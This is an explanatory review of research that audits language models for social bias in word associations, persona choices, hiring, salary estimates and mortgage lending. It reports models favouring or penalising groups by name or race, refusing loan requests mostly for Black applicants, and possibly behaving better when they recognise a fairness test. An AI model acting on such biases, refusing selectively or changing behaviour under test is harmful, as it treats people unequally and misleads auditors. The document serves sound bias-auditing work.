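To see how much the comparison mattered, Bai and colleagues ran a version of the experiment without it, in which GPT-4 wrote one profile instead of two and answered yes or no to a single assignment. They measured the share of "yes" answers.

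| Assignment | Member of a marginalised group | Member of another group |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 97% | 93% |
| Unfavourable | 85% | 59% |

Bai and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was less biased when it did not have to make a comparison, but not completely unbiased. For favourable assignments the bias nearly disappeared, leaving a small difference in favour of marginalised groups. For example, GPT-4 agreed 91 percent of the time that female students should study science, compared with 100 percent for the humanities. But for unfavourable assignments a gap of 26 percentage points remained, which an audit of only favourable assignments would have missed.

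The dialect experiment with tweets in pairs also found more bias when models made comparisons, so the effect is not limited to one set of prompts. Bai and colleagues suggest that post-training may contribute, because people often give feedback by choosing the better of two answers, and their preferences could strengthen biases the model already had. They did not test this hypothesis.

### Models that reason before answering

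All eight models in that study are now old and, unlike many current models, none of them reasoned at length before answering. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated the word association test on newer models with and without such reasoning, using the 15 stereotypes that had produced consistent bias in the original study.

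Claude Opus 4.1's average score fell from 0.59 to 0.18 with reasoning turned on. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.13, against 0.41 for GPT-4.1, which does not reason by default, but they are different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed, from 0.52 to 0.49, and Llama 3.3 stayed at 0.46.

A second experiment helps to explain the improvement. Some neutral words have good or bad associations because of the words they often appear near, as "cause" does with "damage" and "restore" with "peace". Reasoning did not weaken these associations in any of the models. Apsel and Jones think that reasoning may lead a model to apply values it learned in training, rather than make it rely less on associations in general. If they are right, output-level training does more than change how a model answers blunt questions about race, at least when the model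 has time to reason. But they did not test decisions, and they note that the models may only have become better at this particular task.

### Choices made in character

Li and colleagues compared words and actions in six models: four generations of OpenAI's GPT family, Llama 3.1 and Mixtral. They combined three traits (gender, race and political ideology) with four scenarios to make 12 cases. Besides the flood, the scenarios were whether to join a protest against official advice, whether to share a negative article about an opposing election candidate, and whether to train as an astronaut or a plumber.

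The model first writes 100 personas for each group, giving each persona a name, background, personality and preferences. The description must also cover behaviour in the scenario, such as how likely the person would be to evacuate in an emergency. The model then plays each persona and chooses. In the other test, the model answers direct questions about who probably made a given choice, with "unknown" as one of the options. The table compares the two tests by the gap between the highest and lowest group rates.

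| Model | Direct questions: cases with a significant gap | Average gap | Personas: cases with a significant gap | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 12 of 12 | 81 points | 2 of 12 | 7 points |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 9 of 12 | 74 points | 10 of 12 | 55 points |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0 of 12 | 0 points | 9 of 12 | 51 points |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 12 | 8 points | 11 of 12 | 55 points |

The left half of the table shows that output-level correction largely succeeded. By GPT-4o, the only exception was that the model identified the person in the protest scenario as politically liberal all 500 times. The right half shows no comparable improvement. Li and colleagues conclude that this kind of bias has increased as models have advanced, but the entire increase came between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5-turbo. It may not simply have been a change for the worse, since GPT-3's personas mostly gave the same response whatever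 their traits or the details of the scenario, and a model that ignores its persona will show no bias even though it is playing the role poorly.

A model can sensibly answer "unknown" to the direct question even if it makes different choices when playing men and women. For example, if 80 percent of women and 60 percent of men evacuate, and there are equal numbers of each, the probability that an evacuee is a woman is 80/140, or 57 percent. The researchers reviewed several studies that found women evacuate more often than men. They derived six predictions of this kind from research on real behaviour, and GPT-4o's personas matched the direction of all six.

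The gaps are too large to justify as realism, though. In the protest scenario, 99 of 100 Asian personas followed the official advice, while no Black or Native American persona did. The choices also contradicted each other. Almost no conservative personas evacuated, but just over half of the personas with an assigned gender did, although people of any gender can be conservative. The model seems to have let each persona's one stated trait decide its choice.

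The gender and race gaps in the flood scenario disappeared when the researchers gave GPT-4o only names and group labels, or personas with no information about evacuating. The stereotype therefore depended on the persona text, in which GPT-4o had already described how the person would behave in an emergency. The model avoided the stereotype when a question asked for it directly but included it in the personas, and its actions mostly followed those descriptions, so the result is not quite a contrast between words and actions.

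The experiment is stronger evidence about tools that act on a person's behalf or simulate a population than about lending, because a model that predicts an Asian man will stay home from a protest might still assess his loan application fairly.

### The 2026 atlas of agent choices

In November 2026, two members of the same team and new colleagues updated the persona method in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026). They used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and took their scenarios from a US survey of how people spend their time. They paired 268 everyday activities with the same three traits and found significant differences between groups in 506 of the 804 combinations.

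Native American and Pacific Islander personas chose formal channels 40 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for White, Black and Asian personas, when they had options such as booking childcare through a website or texting the provider. Only a quarter of very conservative personas completed the census online, while every persona of any other ideology did. All the non-binary personas at one event made their own name tags instead of taking a printed one. In nearly half of the 506 cases, all 20 personas in at least one group made the same choice, even though they had different backgrounds and personalities.

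The researchers were searching for disparities and let GPT-5.4 rewrite a scenario up to three times if it failed to produce one, so their results don't show that about 63 percent of everyday choices are biased. With four attempts and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm at each, a scenario with no real difference between groups would still enter the atlas up to 19 percent of the time. If no scenario had a real difference, false alarms could account for about 150 cases, far fewer than 506.

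Tests on other models also make chance an unlikely explanation. Alexander and colleagues re-ran 306 of the cases on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. The groups' choices fell in the same relative order in 92.8 percent of the cases with Gemini and 94.1 percent with Qwen. However, these models were given the same personas, so some of the agreement may come from the persona descriptions rather than the models' own associations.

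The atlas contains choices but no direct questions, so it does not show that what GPT-5.4 says differs from what it chooses. It shows that persona stereotypes are still easy to find in a 2026 model. These stereotypes matter most for personal assistants that know a user's background. An assistant that assumes a Native American user prefers informal channels might text a plumber instead of requesting a written estimate, leaving the user with no record if something goes wrong. This risk is plausible, but the researchers tested characters in hypothetical scenarios rather than deployed assistants.

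They also asked 500 Americans to compare pairs of cases and pick the one that most needed review. People often accepted stereotypes that seemed realistic. In one case, female personas were more likely than male ones to set off a siren when a stranger was at the door. One participant objected that this made women look fearful, while another thought it was fitting. Human reviewers may therefore overlook the same stereotypes that a model produces.

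### Biases about groups that do not exist

The stereotypes in all of these experiments already existed in society, so a developer could in principle list them and train a model to avoid each one. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models also form biases about invented groups, for which no such list could exist. The researchers, from Princeton and the University of Chicago, adapted a hiring game used with people in *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*.

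The model acts as a hiring consultant in a fictional city whose residents come from four villages, Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, it sees a job opening and one applicant from each village, recommends one of them, and is told whether that person was a good fit. The goal is to make as many good hires as possible. Every applicant has a 90 percent chance of success at every job, but the model is not told this. If it recommends a Tufa as a doctor and the Tufa succeeds, that success is a reason to choose a Tufa next time, and the model may never get evidence that the others are equally good.

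The 20 occupations fall into four classes, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. To measure how far the model confines each village to certain classes, Wu and colleagues use entropy, which is higher the more evenly something is spread. If $p_j$ is the share of a village's hires that are in class $j$, the stratification index is

$$2-\operatorname{mean}\left(-\sum_{j} p_j\log_2 p_j\right)$$

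where the mean is over villages and repeated games. A village whose hires are spread evenly over the four classes contributes 0. One whose hires are split evenly between two classes contributes 1, and one confined to a single class contributes 2.

Fair random hiring scored 0.25, because 40 hires are too few to come out perfectly even. People scored 0.84. The leading models of the time averaged 1.39, and o3 had the highest score, 1.83. o3 had an association score of only 0.13 in Apsel and Jones's experiment, so doing well on a test of familiar stereotypes did not prevent it from sorting unfamiliar groups into different jobs. Within model families, newer and larger models usually do better on BBQ, but they stratified more in the game. The index for Claude Sonnet 4 was over eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku.

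Which village ended up in a given job class varied from game to game, about as much as it did with human players. The bias therefore came mostly from early luck rather than from associations with the invented names. Claude Sonnet 4 was a partial exception. Its assignments were considerably more consistent when it answered without writing out its reasoning, so it may have started with some preference.

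This is the only experiment here in which models repeatedly chose among job applicants and learned from the results, but the applicants were little more than labels. Real applicants have qualifications, and giving the models more information did lower the index. In a version about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education lowered it by 0.70 on average, although Gemini and Claude stayed at around 0.6. Adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. The 90 percent success rate also gave models little reason to look further after their first good hire. With a rate of 10 percent, stratification fell, but for most models it remained above the level of random hiring.

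The game is more relevant to an agent that keeps a memory of past hires, which could turn a few early successes into a rule about a group. Checking the agent's first decisions would not reveal the problem, because the bias would not have formed yet. The game does not describe a system that judges each application separately and receives no feedback on the people it chose.

The most effective remedy was a prompt announcing a bonus for variety. Adding "Try to be fair in your decisions" had much less effect. The bonus was $1/(1+n)$ points, where $n$ is the number of people from the same village already hired in that class of job, so the first hire earned an extra point, the second half a point and the third a third of a point. With the bonus, almost every model except Gemini spread jobs more evenly than random hiring would. Output-level correction succeeded here because the researchers specified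 the desired outcome in measurable terms. They also knew that the villages were equally able. When groups' success rates do differ, for instance because of unequal education, Wu and colleagues found that the same bonus can reduce the number of successful hires.

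## Matched-application audits of hiring decisions

Only a group label distinguished the villagers in Wu and colleagues' hiring game. Matched-application audits are closer to real recruitment because every applicant has an education and a work history. Recent audits find that most language models treat matched applicants almost alike when judging them one at a time. The remaining gaps are usually under two percentage points and favour Black and female names more often than White and male ones. Salary estimates, however, tend to favour men, and forcing a model to choose between two candidates can produce a much larger gap.

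### The reversal of the racial gap

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) makes the broadest comparison across models. It uses 6,006 entry-level US job postings, sampled to match a set of Fortune 500 firms, with four pairs of applicants for each posting, or 24,024 pairs in all. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The names came from lists that researchers had already used with human employers. Each model received one applicant at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to a callback for a phone screen. A second test compared men and women in 48,048 pairs.

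In the table, a positive gap favours White or male names and a negative gap favours Black or female names. Gaps in parentheses are not statistically distinguishable from zero. The flip rates are calculated from the study's counts of pairs that received different answers.

| Model | Callback rate (race test) | Race gap, points | Flip rate (race test) | Gender gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | 5.8% | +1.92 |
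| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | (−0.14) | 7.4% | (+0.11) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | (−0.16) | 3.7% | −0.53 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | (−0.16) | 11.7% | −0.68 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | (−0.35) | 9.5% | −5.80 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | −0.37 | 8.1% | (−0.03) |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | −0.40 | 6.9% | not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | 3.8% | −1.85 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67 | 2.3% | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | 4.1% | −0.41 |
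| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | 9.2% | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | 5.6% | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | 5.9% | −0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 | 15.2% | −0.84 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, was the only one to favour White names. It called back only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a difference of 510 pairs, or 2.12 percent of the total. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results, for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast, are not statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-5.4-mini, the newest OpenAI model in the study, showed no clear gap on race or gender.

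Gao and colleagues note that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap is larger than the 1.6 points that Kline, Rose and Walters found within employers when they sent about 83,000 applications to large US firms. The comparison depends on the measure. GPT-3.5-turbo called back 91 percent of applicants, so its impact ratio was about 0.98, much closer to parity than the 0.67 in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment. The disparity looks larger when measured by rejections, because the model rejected about 10 percent of applicants with Black names and 8 percent of those with White names.

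Only one result would fail the four-fifths rule, a gender gap in Claude 3 Haiku's callbacks. The model would have passed an audit that tested only race, but it called back about 28 percent of women and 22 percent of men, an impact ratio of 0.79.

Names can change individual decisions even when the overall gap is near zero. GPT-5.4-mini gave the two applicants different answers in 7.4 percent of pairs, more often than GPT-3.5-turbo did, but those answers favored each group of names almost equally often. GPT-oss-120b called back so few people that in nearly half of its callbacks it rejected the same applicant under the other name.

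Some of these flips may have nothing to do with names. Gao and colleagues set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero and treated each decision as fixed. But Morla and colleagues got two different decisions when they sent three identical requests to an open model at temperature zero. The gaps are more reliable than the flip rates, because random flips tend to cancel out over thousands of pairs.

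The audit also gave the models only the firm, job title, location and date for each posting, with no job description. The results therefore reflect quick screening of entry-level applicants in the United States, and a recruiter who supplies a full job description may get different results.

### Whether post-training caused the reversal

Gao and colleagues suggest that models acquire a preference for White names from their original training text, that post-training then overcorrected it into a preference for Black names, and that better techniques have since moved models back towards parity. OpenAI's models fit this account, moving from 2.12 points in favour of White names to 0.61 in favour of Black names and then to roughly zero. If the hypothesis is right, post-training changed decisions as well as text, which is evidence against the view that it only makes models' wording more careful.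 The correction would also have been imprecise, since a model that favours Black applicants by three points still treats applicants differently because of their names.

The study can't confirm this, because it never compares the same model before and after post-training. The models it tests also differ in size, developer and training text. Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names by 3.01 points, while Llama-3.3-70B, released four months later, favoured them by a negligible 0.16. The smaller gap could be due to better training or to the second model being almost nine times as large.

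GPT-3.5-turbo's preference for men was not typical of its generation, at least with the prompts used in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026). That study tested seven models, mostly from around 2023, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2. On average, the models were 14 percent more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé. Tamkin and colleagues had also found favouritism towards women and minorities in 2023.

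Gao and colleagues see further support in a correlation between the race and gender gaps, which could mean that one change in training affected both. Calculated from their published figures, the correlation is about 0.3 across the 13 models with both results, but close to zero without GPT-3.5-turbo. Claude 3 Haiku had by far the largest preference for women but no clear racial gap.

The researchers also switched off hidden reasoning in OpenAI's GPT-5 models, so the finding that GPT-5.4-mini was even-handed applies to immediate one-word answers. An employer might well let a model reason before answering. Apsel and Jones found that reasoning weakened stereotyped word associations in some models, but that does not establish how reasoning affects callbacks.

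### How AgentFairBench separates small effects from noise

When gaps are this small, an audit needs a good estimate of how much a model's answers vary by chance. Morla and colleagues built AgentFairBench around repeated submissions of the same application. They collected 7,909 decisions on hiring, lending and medical triage from Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet, Claude Fable and the open model Llama 3.1 8B. For hiring, they wrote 24 candidate profiles and submitted each under six kinds of name, which signaled a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman.

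An obvious way to look for bias is to take the highest and lowest of the six scores for a profile and ask whether they differ by more than two runs of an identical application. This comparison exaggerates bias, because the range of six random scores is naturally wider than the range of two. Each additional score can widen the range but never narrow it. If $F(x)$ is the probability that a score is at or below $x$, the expected range of $k$ scores is

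$$E[R_k]=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left[1-F(x)^k-(1-F(x))^k\right]dx$$

The expression in square brackets is the probability that $x$ lies between the lowest and highest score. It equals 1 minus the chance that all $k$ scores are at or below $x$, minus the chance that all are above $x$. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected range is $1.128\sigma$ for two scores and $2.534\sigma$ for six. Their ratio is the factor of 2.25 from the earlier discussion of noise.

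The same problem affects yes/no decisions. If a model approves an application 10 percent of the time regardless of the name on it, six submissions will get mixed decisions 47 percent of the time, 2.6 times as often as two submissions will.

The corrected comparison is between the spread across six names and the spread across six repeats. Under the faulty comparison, 32 of 40 combinations of model, domain and prompt seemed to vary more than chance would explain. The correction reduced this to ten. In most of those, the model hardly varied between repeats, so dividing by the noise gave an unreliable result.

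A second test checks whether the groups rank in a consistent order. It shuffles the six name labels within each profile thousands of times and counts how often the group averages differ as much as they do under the real labels. This can reveal a bias too small to widen the spread. For instance, if scores vary by ten points, a two-point penalty is hard to see in one profile but can show up in the average over many.

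Four of the 34 results, all in hiring, remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Two came from Claude Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B when the models decided directly, and two from Claude Sonnet and Claude Fable when the prompt told them to simulate a debate between an advocate and a sceptical reviewer. White male names had the lowest average score in all four, but the highest and lowest groups differed by only 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100.

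A small difference in scores can still matter near a cut-off. When Claude Sonnet made the decisions directly, it advanced 50 percent of applications with White male names and 65 percent of those with Black female names. The impact ratio was 0.77, the only one of the 34 below 0.8. This result is fragile because the difference comes to seven decisions out of 48, from 24 profiles submitted twice.

The direction of the bias is uncertain too. White male names also came last when the researchers averaged the results over a second set of 12 profiles, written after the first. But Claude Haiku gave Black male names the lowest scores, with a spread of 4.5 points, though this result narrowly missed significance. Morla and colleagues say the direction is the finding they would most expect a replication to overturn.

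They had predicted that more elaborate procedures would increase bias. To test this, they asked models to decide directly, to reason step by step, to simulate the two-person debate, or to consider requesting more information. A control prompt was as long as the step-by-step prompt but didn't ask for reasoning. Disparities did not grow steadily with complexity, but the experiment was too small to rule out moderate growth.

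### Newer models and a test fixed in advance

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, reused 12 of these hiring profiles, along with profiles from the other two domains, and chose their main test before collecting any data. They paired each profile with 40 names and tested five newer models: Kimi K3, Qwen3.5-397B, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, gave yes/no decisions and ranked candidates in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction.

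In yes/no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and White names was 0.2 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero. The experiment would probably have detected a gap of 0.5 percentage points, so this is good evidence that any average bias in these models was very small under those conditions. Ratings favoured Black names by 0.047 points on the five-point scale, but this difference was also not statistically significant after correction.

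The models may have behaved well because they recognised a fairness test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed them four copies of one application under different names and later asked what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time. They almost never described single applications that way, so recognition of the test is not an obvious explanation for the even ratings and yes/no decisions. It remains possible, though, because the models suspected a test in single applications much more often when "a test of fairness" was one of the answers offered.

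Two models repeated the hiring ratings with reasoning switched on. The small advantage for Black names fell from 0.075 to 0.009, but the margins of error overlap, so this is only weak evidence that reasoning might remove the advantage.

### Callbacks and salaries

In the experiment by Gerszberg and colleagues, the models rated women as more qualified than men and hired them more often, but all except GPT-4 and Gemini recommended lower pay for women on average. The widest pay gap for any model was under three cents on the dollar with all industries combined. The researchers asked about hiring and pay separately, so the models were not lowering the offer to someone they had just agreed to hire.

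In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) examined salaries on a larger scale. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) estimated a salary, recommended jobs and wrote a short assessment. Each model did this twice, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert with fairness training.

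Every model gave the male versions higher average salary estimates in both roles, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent, or $756 to $2,715 a year. Telling the models to base the estimate on the name alone usually widened the gap. Assigning them the role of a fairness-trained expert did not reliably narrow it. When the models considered the whole profile, only GPT-3.5's gap changed significantly between the two roles, falling by $321.

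The matched applications differed in wording as well as name. In one example, the female version is Mrs. Emily Walker, an "understanding" professional and "people manager", while the male version is Mr. Ryan Allen, a "technical" professional and "technical lead". A recruiter might reasonably expect a technical lead to earn more than a people manager, so the wording could explain part of the gap.

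Keita and colleagues ran a further experiment on 300 résumés and four of the models, varying the descriptions separately from the name, title and pronouns. The male-coded descriptions raised the salary in every case. With the descriptions held fixed, a male name, title and pronouns raised the salary by 1.2 to 1.5 percent in three of the four models when the models acted as the ordinary recruiter, but only in Llama when they acted as the senior expert.

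GPT-4o-mini favoured women by 1.85 points in Gao and colleagues' callback test and men by $899 in Keita and colleagues' main salary test. These results need not conflict, because the salary gap in this model appears to come from the wording of the descriptions. With the descriptions held fixed, a male name and pronouns did not raise its estimates.

Random variation may explain the differences between the jobs GPT-4o-mini recommended for men and women. Its top-five lists for the male and female versions of a résumé often had only two or three titles in common, but in a small check on eight résumés, two answers to an identical prompt overlapped no more than the answers for a man and a woman did.

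### Judging one candidate or choosing between two

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative US think tank, published the audit *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* in January 2026. Rozado (2026) asked 20 models to choose between two people based on paired documents, such as performance evaluations or mortgage applications, one with a man's name and the other with a woman's. Each pair appeared twice, with the genders swapped the second time. When being chosen was desirable, as with a promotion or a loan, the models picked the woman 56.4 percent of the time.

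A model that ignored gender and chose consistently would pick the same document both times, and so would choose the woman exactly 50 percent of the time. The models chose the woman 56.4 percent of the time, so they must have chosen her both times in at least 12.8 percent of the document pairs. The preference nearly vanished when being chosen was undesirable, as with a layoff or an eviction, where the models picked the man 51.3 percent of the time. Differences between ethnic groups were tiny or absent.

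*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes an evaluation by Rozado of 22 models and 70 professions that found a preference for women in nearly every model. Rozado tested only paired choices. In an earlier study, models favoured women when comparing résumés in pairs but came closer to parity when they assessed each résumé separately.

The format accounts for part of the difference, since even a slight preference can settle a choice between two similar candidates. Other slight influences, such as the order of the candidates, can also settle it. In Rozado's study, the models chose the candidate listed first in the prompt 57.2 percent of the time, a slightly larger effect than gender had.

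Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, show that measured discrimination can depend greatly on whether the model may call a tie. They tested nine open models on résumés with short passages that hinted at an applicant's ethnic background. When the models had to choose between a minority and an Anglo applicant, the impact ratio was 0.39, which would suggest severe discrimination. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models declared one at least 94 percent of the time, and the disparity disappeared. When the models scored applicants separately, the scores of minority and Anglo applicants differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100.

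Chen and Xiao attribute the forced-choice result to the test format, since the models mostly chose whichever résumé came first and also preferred résumés with more content. That is a good reason not to read 0.39 as a measure of prejudice. But an employer with one vacancy has to choose even between equally rated applicants, and if its software forces that choice, these arbitrary preferences will affect real applicants.

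Comparing candidates directly does not always increase bias. Across the 18 models in *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), measured bias was larger when models scored and shortlisted applicants than when they compared them directly. But in *FairFund-Bench* (2026), which concerns charitable aid, models favoured minority claimants when rating claimants separately and penalised some minority claimants when ranking claimants together. Vohra and Ravikiran did not find the same reversal when they looked for it in hiring, although their models could give tied ranks.

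### Why the audits disagree

Selectivity can make biases of the same strength look very different, as the earlier example with cut-offs showed. The same calculation in reverse gives an estimate of a model's underlying preference. Suppose that callbacks depend on normally distributed hidden scores. If the callback rates for two groups are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the difference between their average scores, in standard deviations, is

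$$\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard normal distribution with a share $p$ below it. Applied to Gao and colleagues' results, this gives:

| Model and test | Callback rate | Gap | Difference in hidden scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, race | 91% | 2.12 points for White names | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, race | 42% | 3.01 points for Black names | 0.08 |
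| Qwen3.5-397B, race | 49% | 1.04 points for Black names | 0.03 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, gender | 25% | 5.80 points for women | 0.18 |

Llama-3.1-8B has a larger gap than GPT-3.5-turbo but, on this estimate, a weaker underlying preference. GPT-3.5-turbo approved nearly everyone, so names could change few of its decisions. At a callback rate of 50 percent, its preference would have produced a gap of about 5 points. These figures are rough because real scores may not be normally distributed.

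The conversion also shows that two audits can find the same effect size but differ on whether it is significant. Gao and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-397B significantly favoured Black names, while Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant effect in the same model. Vohra and Ravikiran's estimate from the model's ratings was an advantage of 0.03 standard deviations for Black names, the same as in the table, but only Gao and colleagues' audit was large enough to distinguish so small an effect from zero.

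Prompts affect the results in several ways. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, asking models for a rationale tended to increase bias. In Gerszberg and colleagues' experiment, asking for reasons also made models more selective, with a 15 to 40 percent lower likelihood of hiring anyone. Gaps between groups can also appear when the prompt includes realistic details about the company. Gao and colleagues used the same instructions and postings in their race and gender tests, but GPT-oss-120b's callback rate was 13 percent in the race test and 45 percent in the gender test, a difference they do not explain.

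Design mistakes can also create a gap. When Vohra and Ravikiran tested other wordings of their instructions, one version seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points. However, their schedule had assigned weaker applications, on average, to Black names. When they compared ratings of the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01 points.

A name suggests more than race. The names in AgentFairBench also differed in social class and in how foreign they seemed. When Morla and colleagues asked two models about the names alone, one model judged the Hispanic names to belong to someone born abroad in 70 percent of ratings and the other in 100 percent, compared with at most 10 percent for the Black and White names. A gap for Hispanic names could therefore be a response to presumed immigration status, and it might not appear with another set of names.

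## Matched-application audits of lending decisions

A lender decides whether to approve a loan and what interest rate to charge, and in the United States it must give specific reasons when it turns someone down. A gap between groups can close in one part of the decision and persist in another, much as GPT-4o-mini called back more women than men for jobs but estimated higher salaries for men. In real lending, *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* finds that automated underwriting is associated with smaller racial gaps in access to loans but slightly larger gaps in their cost. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) explains that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction.

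Audits of language models from 2023 and 2024 found gaps in both approval and price, and the price gap was more persistent. Newer models have shown no clear approval gap, but there is much less evidence on the rates they would charge.

### An experiment with 1,000 mortgage applications

In March 2024, finance researchers Bowen, Stein and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo whether it would discriminate in evaluating loan applications, and it replied that its responses "do not take into account any personal characteristics of individuals". They then tested its decisions in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2024), using 1,000 real applications for 30-year mortgages from records that US lenders file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. The figures here come from the August 2025 version of the paper.

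Each prompt listed the applicant's income, debt-to-income ratio, loan amount, property value and state, and ended with a line stating the applicant's race. The public records omit credit scores, so the researchers tested each application with scores of 640, 715 and 790. With two races and three scores, each application produced six prompts. The model had to approve or deny the loan and choose an interest rate between 3 and 10 percent, in steps of half a percentage point.

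GPT-4 Turbo approved 96 percent of the applications labelled white and 87 percent of those labelled Black, a gap of 8.5 percentage points before rounding. The impact ratio was about 0.91, above the four-fifths threshold, but the model denied Black applicants about three times as often as white applicants. It also quoted Black applicants interest rates that were 0.35 percentage points higher on average.

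The researchers ran the same test on seven other models. In the table, positive gaps mean worse treatment of Black applicants, and the approval gaps in parentheses are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

| Model | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Approval gap, points | Rate gap, basis points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 74% | 42% | 31.9 | 47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 90% | 82% | 8.3 | 37 |
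| GPT-4 | 87% | 87% | (−0.3) | 9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96% | 87% | 8.5 | 35 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 97% | 96% | 1.1 | 19 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84% | 74% | 9.8 | 24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 0 | 7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 99% | 99% | (0.3) | 24 |

All eight models charged Black applicants more. Three of them would have passed an audit of approvals alone, two because they approved almost everyone. When the researchers repeated the GPT-4 Turbo test three months later, the gaps had grown to 13.5 points and 44 basis points.

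Claude 3 Opus answered nearly every request about a white applicant but only 74 percent of those about a Black applicant, even after up to ten attempts. It typically refused by objecting to the inclusion of race and recommending a loan officer. The model applied this caution, which looks like what developers want from post-training, almost entirely to Black applicants. If refusals count as failures to approve, the approval rates become 84 percent for white applicants and about 55 percent for Black applicants.

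### Credit risk and indirect signals of race

The gaps were wider for riskier borrowers. At a credit score of 654, GPT-4 Turbo's estimated gaps were 13.3 points in approvals and 47 basis points in interest rates. At 790, the same estimates imply gaps of about 3 points and 21 basis points. High debts and small down payments also widened the gaps. The cut-off effect described earlier explains part of the pattern in approvals. It explains the pattern in interest rates less easily, because rates have no single cut-off.

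Bowen and colleagues tested whether race carries information about risk that the application leaves out, as a lender might argue. They used 1,000 approved loans with real credit scores and repayment records. After they accounted for credit score, debt and down payment, GPT-4 Turbo's rates were 43 basis points higher for Black borrowers than for white borrowers when the prompt stated race. When the prompt omitted race, the difference was 5.5 basis points and not statistically significant. Black and white borrowers did not differ significantly in how often they fell behind on payments, but this comparison is weak because its margin of error was about eight percentage points either way and only about 10 percent of borrowers fell behind.

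Real underwriting software should not be told an applicant's race, so the more realistic tests used proxies. Distinctively Black names lowered GPT-4 Turbo's approvals by 1.3 percentage points and raised its interest rates by 10 basis points. Moving the applicant from the city with the smallest Black share of residents in the state to the one with the largest raised interest rates by 6 basis points but had no significant effect on approvals. These gaps are far smaller than those found when race was stated.

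### What a small rate difference costs

For a loan of $P$ dollars with a monthly interest rate $r$ and $n$ monthly payments, each payment is

$$\frac{P\,r}{1-(1+r)^{-n}}$$

Bowen and colleagues use the example of two borrowers with credit scores of 654 who each take out a 30-year mortgage of $334,000. The white borrower pays 5.41 percent annual interest and the Black borrower pays 5.88 percent, a difference of 47 basis points.

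| | White borrower | Black borrower | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual rate | 5.41% | 5.88% | 0.47 points |
| Monthly payment | $1,878 | $1,977 | $99 |
| Total interest over 30 years | $341,900 | $377,700 | about $35,700 |

A borrower who sells the house or refinances after a few years loses much less. Both borrowers appear as approvals in the data, so an audit that counts only approvals would miss this cost.

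### The instruction to use no bias

The researchers then repeated the GPT-4 Turbo test with one sentence added before each question: "You should use no bias in making this decision." In a separate test, they instead told the model to comply with fair-lending law.

| Prompt | Approval gap | Rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 8.5 points | 35 basis points |
| Use no bias | about 0 | 14 basis points |
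| Comply with fair-lending law | 2.4 points | 25 basis points |

The first instruction is one of the clearest successes for output-level debiasing in a decision task. This single sentence eliminated the approval gap at every credit score, even though the prompt still included the applicant's race. The approval rate for white applicants barely changed.

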